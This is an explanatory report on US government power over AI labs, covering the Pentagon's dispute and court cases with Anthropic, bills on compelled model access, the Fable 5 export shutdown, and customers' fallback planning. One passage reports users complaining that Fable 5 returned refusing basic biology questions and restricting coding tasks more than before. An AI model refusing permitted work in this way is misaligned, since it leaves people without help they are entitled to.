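The dispute over Claude's permitted uses matters for early access because it shows what the government can do to a supplier that rejects a contract term.

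American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These facts, which neither side disputed, come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

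Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a practical reason for each restriction. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons without a human, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways existing law had not anticipated, so requiring uses to be "lawful" was less restrictive than it seemed. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the terms.

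On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At the February 24 meeting he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions or designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the act would treat Anthropic as essential and the designation would treat it as a danger to national security.

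Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon made the designation formal in early March.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that a military can't depend on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), while accepting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a potential saboteur, because the restrictions were only written terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude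 and had no technical means of stopping a use it objected to.

### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth used two laws with separate routes to court, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: left the designation in place |
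| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |
| Can openly stated contract limits make a supplier a risk? | No | Yes, whatever the supplier's motive |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but the law required Hegseth to consider milder measures first, and she found no sign that he had. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's rules assign such assessments to its intelligence under secretary.

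The Pentagon's explanation also changed. On March 17 Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. A week later he had dropped that claim and described only the danger of a sabotaged update. The strongest evidence against the Pentagon's explanation is an email he sent Anthropic the day after the designation was final, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Few officials would negotiate a new contract with a company they believed might sabotage its software.

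The D.C. Circuit gave more deference to the Pentagon's judgement on national security. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk with verbs such as "sabotage" and "manipulate", which Anthropic argued imply bad intent. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and concluded that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The quotation comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

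Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agreed that the majority had relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress had written about the threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading fits the word "sabotage" better, but the majority's is the law in that court for now.

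The full court had not decided by November 20 whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch, but three cases are a small sample.

Both rulings can stand at once. The designation under § 4713 still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon purchases it covers, including subcontractors' work, but Lin's ruling removed the much wider bans. A company that makes aircraft parts for the Pentagon shouldn't use Claude on that contract, but can use it in its civilian business. The wider bans would have cost Anthropic far more. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not rebut evidence that reinstating all its measures would cut Anthropic's defence-related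 revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### From rules on use to rules on access

The government can require early access by contract without a new law, but only if the lab agrees. If the Pentagon's next contract required the supplier to show it each new model 30 days before release, a lab could reject the term and lose the sale. A lab that signed and later refused access would breach the contract.

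The September ruling gives officials another threat to use against a reluctant supplier. Still, designating a lab merely for withholding an unreleased model would stretch the law, which deals with interference in products the government buys. A lab that withholds its next model hasn't interfered with anything the government is using. Officials would have a somewhat better argument if the model were an update to one already running on military systems, since the Pentagon told Lin's court that updates were its real worry.

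These terms mostly do not apply to labs that sell nothing to the government, but few leading labs are in that position after the May agreements on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Civilian agencies buy much of their technology through the General Services Administration (GSA). In August 2025 the GSA agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches of government, but it cut the company off after Trump's order in February. In March 2026 the agency proposed a standard clause for AI contracts that resembles the Pentagon's. The draft would give the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose and require suppliers to use American AI systems. The clause would bind a supplier only once it was in that supplier's contract.

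Neither of those terms gives the government a model before release. The American-systems rule would mainly affect companies that build products on other people's models. For example, a software firm whose product runs on downloaded Chinese weights would have to replace the model before selling to agencies that use the clause.

### Bills and proposals in Washington

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create the clearest duty to give the government access. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme and every developer of an "advanced" AI system to take part. Developers would have to hand over material on request, which could include the model's code, training data and weights.

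The bill counts a system as advanced if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A lab can work out that number before training begins, so this threshold is much more predictable than the NSA's secret one. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. The bill would cover a huge model that was bad at hacking and miss a small one that was good at it.

A developer that didn't comply could not deploy the system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. Developers would have to take part and supply the material before deploying, but the bill doesn't require them to pass the tests. It would therefore make access compulsory without giving the Energy Department an explicit veto over each release, although the department could still delay a launch by repeatedly asking for more material.

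The minimum fine would be small for a large lab. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, and the minimum is less than 4% of that. The ban on deployment would matter more, because big customers don't want to build on a product sold illegally.

The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. The same deadline applies to two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress described in August as early attempts to deal with frontier AI. The Center's proposal is mainly about halting models. It says Congress may need to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision. These safeguards would apply whatever law the president used.

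Such a law would give a future shutdown a firmer legal basis, but customers might still be better off than they were in June. The law would guarantee court review, and a time limit would help a business decide whether to wait or switch to another model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that helped organise the September letter about the secret testing framework, published a proposal in October. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it would make companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. Companies would have to provide information rather than access, but the requirement would cover a stage that a test just before release can miss. If a lab's models were doing much of its research, officials would learn that progress was speeding up before the next model was ready to test. The proposal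 has no legal force unless lawmakers or officials adopt it.

### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither requires a developer to give state officials access to a model.

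California comes closer by requiring large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. State officials can learn something about an unreleased model this way, but only what the developer has chosen to assess.

These laws require companies to publish their frameworks, which helps customers in a way that federal testing currently doesn't. A business comparing two labs can read what each has promised to do before a release and ask about it when negotiating a contract.

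### Constitutional limits

#### Free speech

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it happens. Requiring a lab to show a model to testers doesn't stop it from publishing anything, so a free speech challenge to testing alone would probably fail. The challenge would be stronger if the lab had to wait for permission to release the model.

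Mark and Scher (2025) concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They relied partly on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal judge agreed with Bernstein that the rule restrained speech. The appeals court distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights look more like object code, since they are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn an author's ideas. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts, so the question remains open.

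Even if models count as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a release approval system with proper procedural safeguards. They favour such systems, which may make them optimistic. Their reasoning implies that a system with secret criteria and no decision deadline would be easier to challenge in court. The current framework avoids this problem only because it is voluntary.

To restrict the publication of research, the government would have to meet a much stricter test by showing that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. If the NSA turned its reported request about cryptography research into an order not to publish, it would have to meet this test. It might succeed for a working attack on the encryption that banks use today, but would have more difficulty with a general mathematical method.

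Forcing a lab to change its model raises another free speech question. If a lab's training choices are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's choice of articles, an order to remove Claude's limits on surveillance might compel Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some choices made through algorithms are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

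The free speech argument that has actually succeeded is simpler. Lin's finding of retaliation doesn't depend on whether a model is speech.

#### Clear words from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize the executive branch to use a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court recently applied the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Mark and Scher conclude that, for the same reason, a system for approving AI models would need a new statute.

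The doctrine is less of an obstacle to using the Defense Production Act, because Congress clearly meant that law to compel companies. A priority order for a model already on sale would probably survive. According to Rozenshtein, the government's position gets harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. Compulsory testing of every frontier model before release and a rule letting officials choose the first customers would both be far from that.

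A statute as explicit as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would largely remove this objection. The lab could then dispute whether the procedure was fair, and Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define exactly what right a lab has to develop a model and when that right begins. They also warn that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with the technology.

### The routes compared

| Route | What triggers it | What it could compel | Strength in December 2026 |
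|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: information | A demand from the president or a delegated official | Reports and test results; perhaps inspection of the model | Good for reports and weak for the model, if the power is still in force |
| Defense Production Act: priority orders | A defence order with priority status | Faster delivery of a product the lab already supplies | Good after release, weak before |
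| Defense Production Act: forced contracts and allocation | A presidential finding that national defence requires it | Delivery of an unreleased model; perhaps limits on other customers | Uncertain, with little court history |
| Contract terms | A lab's wish to sell to the government | Whatever the lab signs, including early access | Strong over labs that want the business |
| Supply chain designation | A finding by the Defense Secretary | Nothing directly, but exclusion puts pressure on the lab | One upheld and one struck down, with rehearing requested |
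| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Testing, code and weights, with no deployment until the lab complies | None unless Congress passes it |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal | Use of AI to develop new models | Information about that use | None unless lawmakers or officials adopt it |
| California and New York laws | A developer's size and the scale of its models | Published frameworks and incident reports | Binding in California and from January 1 in New York, but no access to models |

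## Which labs a customer can rely on

All the leading American labs are subject to the same government, so a customer can't avoid government restrictions by choosing one lab over another. The customer can, however, work out which restriction would hurt it most and have a replacement ready.

A customer relies on a lab for three separate things:

- Availability: the model keeps running.
- Staff access: everyone at the company who needs the model may use it.
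- Stable behaviour: the model doesn't start answering differently without warning.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on the evening of June 12, 2026, and brought it back on July 1. Those 18 days are about 5% of a year. Software companies often promise business customers 99.9% uptime, which allows 8 hours and 46 minutes of downtime a year, so an 18-day outage would use up 49 years' allowance.

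The shutdown was milder for most customers than that comparison suggests, because Anthropic's older models kept running. A company that could accept somewhat weaker answers could move its work to Claude Opus 4.8. The same order would have done far more damage six months after launch, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have built much on it.

Security teams had less use for a weaker model. The security leaders who asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions argued that the order disarmed defenders while a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, filled the gap (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*).

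Some companies may have depended on Fable 5 without choosing to. Greenberg Traurig singled out software that automatically adopts a lab's latest model. A company using such software could have switched to Fable 5 on Tuesday and lost its service on Friday evening.

Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer to regain access than Anthropic's direct customers. Their access returned soon after July 1, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which gives no exact date. A cloud account can still make it easier to switch labs, because the big cloud companies sell several labs' models.

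Nobody knew on June 12 that the shutdown would last 18 days. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* pointed out that Anthropic didn't control when the models would return. A company that expects a three-week outage can wait, but without a return date it must decide whether to rebuild its product on another model, and may pay for that work just before the old model comes back.

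### Access for all staff

The June order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. As a result, no customer had to run Fable 5 for some employees and not others. Legion LegalTech, which has Canadian staff and sued over the order, lost the model for its American staff too.

If labs learn to check nationality reliably, they could respond to the next order by cutting off only foreigners and keep serving Americans. Most American firms would lose less than they did in June. Their foreign employees might lose access for longer, because fewer American customers would be pressing the government to back down.

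There may already have been a narrower case. Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark* claims that before June 12 the administration ordered Anthropic to revoke access for SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company. A software vendor's newsletter is weak evidence, but if the claim is right, officials can cut off one foreign customer without other customers noticing.

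### Changes in behaviour and terms

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that after Fable 5 came back, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. Anthropic had warned about the coding restrictions a day before the model returned, which is too little time for a business to retest a product.

Anthropic also changed the terms of sale. On most subscription plans, customers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 through July 7, and after that they would have to pay by usage. Anthropic later moved the date to July 12. No government condition described in published accounts required these terms, so they look like an ordinary commercial decision.

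On June 11, a day before the government's order, Microsoft was already limiting many employees' use of Fable 5 because Anthropic stored data for at least 30 days, and for up to two years if its systems flagged the content (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*). A customer that plans only for government orders will miss problems like a lab's data retention policy.

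### Five customers compared

A second American lab helps a customer if the government acts against one company, because an order like the June one leaves the other labs' models running. It helps less if the government makes a rule for all labs, which would affect the customer's main lab and backup on the same day.

| Customer | Demand that matters most | Does a second US lab help? |
|---|---|---|
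| US firm with foreign staff | A ban by nationality | Yes against an order to one lab, no against a general rule |
| European company | The same ban, which would cut off most or all of its staff | Yes against an order to one lab, no against a general rule |
| Allied government | Official influence over who gets a model first | Somewhat, but the same officials influence both labs |
| Pentagon contractor | Contract terms, and the exclusion of a lab that rejects them | Yes, more than for anyone else here |
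| User of downloaded Chinese weights | A ban on Chinese models in certain kinds of work | Yes, as a replacement if a ban comes |

Suppose the American firm has 40 engineers, ten of them on work visas. If an order covers only one lab, those ten can switch to another lab's model, and the firm loses little beyond having to run two tools. If a general rule covers the newest models from every lab, those ten would have to use older models while their colleagues could still use the newest ones.

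A European company would lose access for most or all of its staff at once, since few of them are likely to be Americans. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called the shutdown a "wake-up call" on June 13. The next day, the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). But the order already treated every foreign country alike, from France to Russia, so an exemption for allies would help European companies more than equal treatment would.

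Allied governments were looking for special treatment. At the G7 summit in Évian, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" mechanism to get around the American block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Such a mechanism could help a ministry or a national security agency but not a carmaker in Stuttgart.

Having a second lab to rely on has sometimes helped these governments, but not always. The European Commission had a cybersecurity model from OpenAI while it waited for Anthropic's Mythos. But when the White House wanted British testers to wait for new models in September, it asked both OpenAI and Anthropic.

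The Pentagon contractor benefits most from a second American lab because its problem comes from one company's refusal. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and other labs accepted them, so a contractor that can't use Claude on a military contract can turn to one of those labs. The Pentagon itself announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", Fortune (2026) reported.

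The risk of losing the use of downloaded weights is almost independent of the risk to labs. An order against Claude wouldn't affect a Chinese model running on the customer's own servers, and Claude would still be available if Chinese models were banned. A company that uses both is therefore better protected than one that uses two American labs, unless its work falls under a ban on Chinese models.

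### What a shutdown might cost

A customer can estimate its yearly exposure with one multiplication:

Expected loss per year = chance of a shutdown in a year × length in days × value lost per day on the fallback model

The figures that follow are illustrative. A company earns $20,000 a day from a product that runs on a lab's newest model. If it has to use an older model from the same lab, the product gets worse and earnings fall by $2,000 a day. The chance of a shutdown is 10% a year, and a shutdown lasts 18 days.

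| Preparation | Loss if the shutdown happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback at all | 18 × $20,000 = $360,000 | $36,000 |
| Fallback that takes five days to get working | 5 × $20,000 + 13 × $2,000 = $126,000 | $12,600 |
| Tested fallback, ready at once | 18 × $2,000 = $36,000 | $3,600 |

Few companies would have been in the top row in June, because they could still switch to Anthropic's older models. Most could have gained $90,000 per shutdown by preparing, which is the difference between the other two rows. If testing and upkeep cost $5,000 a year, they pay for themselves once the yearly chance of a shutdown exceeds 5.6%.

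Working backwards like this helps because nobody knows the real chance of a shutdown. Five large American developers have testing agreements with the government, and one of them had a shutdown in 2026, which suggests a risk of 20% per lab per year. But a standard 95% confidence interval for one event in five lab-years runs from about 0.5% a year to more than one shutdown a year for each lab. Even that range assumes that every lab faces the same risk and that the government's behaviour won't change. Separate estimates for each lab, such as 3% for OpenAI and 15% for Anthropic, are therefore guesses.

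Suppose the company adds a second American lab, whose newest model is nearly as good for its purposes, so that switching to it loses $500 a day in earnings. If the 10% chance is split into 8% for an order against the first lab and 2% for a rule covering the newest models of every American lab, the expected loss is 0.08 × 18 × $500 plus 0.02 × 18 × $2,000, or $1,440 a year. That compares with $3,600 if the older model is its only backup, so the second lab is worth having if it costs less than $2,160 a year to keep ready. If the general rule is instead the 8% risk and the order against the first lab the 2% risk, the saving falls to $540.

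For this company, testing a fallback matters much more than who supplies it. That would change if the restriction covered all of one lab's models. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using any of Anthropic's technology, so they needed a fallback from another supplier, not an older Claude model.

An average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. The company with the untested fallback has an expected loss of $12,600 a year, which it can easily bear, but it would lose either nothing or $126,000. If it has $100,000 in the bank, the shutdown could put it out of business.

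### Getting a fallback ready

Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check, before switching models, whether their own policies, promises to customers, data-handling restrictions, validation procedures or industry rules require a review of the new model. A bank that has spent two months validating Fable 5 for checking loan documents can't move to another model over a weekend unless it has already validated that one too. It would also have to repeat the work whenever either model changes.

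Other companies' software, such as a sales platform or coding tool, may keep sending requests to a suspended model under a name the customer doesn't recognise, so Greenberg Traurig suggests reviewing model names, aliases and routing. A customer should also ask its software vendors which model they would use instead, because a fallback from its main lab would leave the customer less protected than it thinks.

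A second lab may be overloaded when the customer needs it, because everyone else cut off by the same order will want it too. Only reserved capacity solves this, and the customer has to pay for it even in years without a cutoff.

To judge whether they can rely on a lab, customers can ask how long it keeps older models on sale, whether it lets them stay on an exact version, how much notice it gives before changing a filter, and how long it stores data. They can infer little about these policies from the lab's reputation, and the policies can differ between two models from the same lab.

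### Contract terms on government orders

No contract can oblige a lab to disobey the Commerce Department. A customer can still ask the lab to do four things:

- tell it about an order on the day it arrives, where the law allows
- keep a named older model available for a stated period
- never substitute another model without telling it
- let it leave and recover prepaid fees if a suspension lasts beyond a set number of days

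Refunds cover little of what a customer loses when a model is shut off. If the company in the example pays its lab $1,000 a day, 18 days' fees come to $18,000, or 5% of what it would lose without a fallback. A customer who pays by usage has no fees to recover, because it isn't billed while the model is off. Suppliers rarely agree to cover a customer's lost business, and many contracts excuse them altogether when a government order prevents them from providing the service.

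The promise to keep an older model available is the most valuable of the four terms, but it doesn't help if the order covers that model too. The right to end the contract helps when a shutdown lasts a long time. Large customers may get such terms, but a small firm usually has to accept the lab's standard contract.

### Nationality records

Greenberg Traurig also recommends mapping which users, business units and countries have access to a restricted model. A company with good records could cut off the right people within hours and prove it afterwards.

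Those records would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic made the decision and had no arrangement for relying on its customers' checks. They would help if labs agreed beforehand to accept a customer's certification that only permitted staff use its account. A lab facing criminal penalties might still refuse to trust that certification.

Keeping the records creates a risk of discrimination claims, because a manager who can see everyone's immigration status may start giving the best projects to citizens. Recording only whether each person is a "foreign person" under export law reveals less than a list of nationalities and avoids mistakenly shutting out permanent residents.

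### European models

A European lab running its models on European servers would not have had to obey the June letter, which was addressed to Anthropic. Clubic's headline was that Europe needs American AI and that this is precisely the problem. A European model can be good enough for translating documents or sorting customers' emails, so it can protect part of a company's work. If a company needs the strongest model for hard programming or finding software flaws, the fallback will probably be weaker, which raises the daily loss in the calculation.

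A company that moves to a European model but runs it on an American cloud still depends on an American supplier. It avoids orders aimed at American models but is still exposed to orders aimed at cloud services.

### Chinese open-weight models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. One question in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) was whether companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

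Airbnb and DoorDash said they used Chinese models but had no contract with a Chinese developer and had not paid one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company's AI assistant and its guests and hosts. Another version summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

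Airbnb's access is very secure. Alibaba can't switch off Airbnb's copy of the model, so the Commerce Department can't cut Airbnb off by writing to Alibaba. The copy's behaviour also stays the same until Airbnb changes it. According to IANS, the committees accepted that user data is much less likely to reach China when the models run on American servers.

But a model that never changes also keeps any faults it has. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A company that tests a downloaded model only on its own customer questions wouldn't notice if the model wrote less secure code on other subjects.

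The committees' main argument is about dependence. They compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees believe AI will be harder to remove, because companies can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

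DoorDash's experience supports only part of this warning. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models. That is very different from removing thousands of radios from rural phone masts. The warning is more convincing for a company that doesn't know which models are in the software it buys, because it would have to find them before it could replace them.

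The terms for using Chinese models could also get worse. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new Chinese licences require certain big businesses to negotiate their own terms with the developer, and Beijing has reportedly considered keeping its strongest models from foreign users. Neither measure would disable a copy that a company already has, but either could leave the company with an ageing model while competitors move on. Chinese models therefore carry a political risk similar to the one a customer may have left an American lab to avoid.

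Some of the dangers in the House report come from criminals and spies using Chinese models, not from companies running them. In late September and early October, attackers breached several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. The committees also cited an American lab's finding that a new open-weight model from Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Refusing to use Qwen for customer service wouldn't protect a bank in Ohio from either threat, though both are reasons to want good defensive tools.

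The committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). None is law. A food delivery company can reasonably keep using Chinese models while it finds out how long replacing them would take. A defence contractor or a power company would be unwise to start a large project on Chinese models now, because a ban could arrive before the project has paid for itself.

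### The risk factors in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, became public on October 26. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

The most important passage for buyers is Anthropic's warning to investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections, however the litigation ends. The warning is useful to anyone negotiating with Anthropic, because it shows that the company knows customers may ask for such protections.

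The company wrote that it may suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from Trump's February order and the Pentagon's designation, according to Business Standard. It also warned that the June export controls could harm its reputation.

Anthropic's IPO filing also warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's position on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). This gives customers limited reason to prefer a lab that keeps quieter, because the filing gives no probability and a lab that isn't selling shares doesn't have to publish a comparable list of risks.

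Other risk factors would apply to any American lab. According to the summary in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), future laws or orders could stop Anthropic from serving customers linked to China, require technical controls on access, or limit where it deploys its models. A European carmaker with a Chinese shareholder could lose access under the first of these restrictions while other European companies kept theirs.

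### Whether customers actually switched

Anthropic's revenue gives no sign that customers left in large numbers. It was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) used a slightly lower early figure and put growth over three months at 45%.

The dates strengthen this evidence. The whole shutdown fell in the second quarter, and the third began on July 1, the day Fable 5 returned. The third-quarter figure therefore reflects what customers did once they knew that the government could switch the model off. The company had an operating loss that quarter, but it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power, which a company losing its customers would hardly need.

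Still, the revenue might have grown faster without the order. Mowshowitz considered 45% disappointing by Anthropic's standards and thought the company had struggled against OpenAI. He attributed this to the quality of its recent models, a strong rival product and Fable's data retention, and didn't list the export controls as a cause. In August, a Ukrainian report by 24 Канал (*Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*) described business customers moving from Fable 5 to cheaper models from OpenAI and Chinese companies, and gave price as the reason.

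FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, had predicted something similar in June. After the order, it lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by May 21, 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. But it attributed the drop to the extra disclosure Anthropic would have to make rather than to lost demand.

A few customers may have left quietly because of the order, but their departures wouldn't be visible in the totals for a company this large. Many more may have added a second lab without spending less on Claude, which would be the sensible response and wouldn't affect Anthropic's revenue. David Linthicum, a longtime cloud analyst, told Fortune that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention.

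The Pentagon is the clearest case of a customer that switched, but it switched because of its own dispute with Anthropic, months before the export controls. The American companies in the House investigation didn't choose Chinese models in response to the June order either. They chose them for price, flexibility and performance, and the committees began asking about those models in April.

Foreign governments mostly tried to get more access. The G7 leaders discussed how to become trusted partners, and the European Commission kept seeking access to Mythos after the controls ended. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that restrictions like these give countries a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or find less restrictive suppliers. They may well do so, but building a frontier model takes years, and a government that needs to find flaws in its hospitals' software this winter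 still has to ask an American lab.
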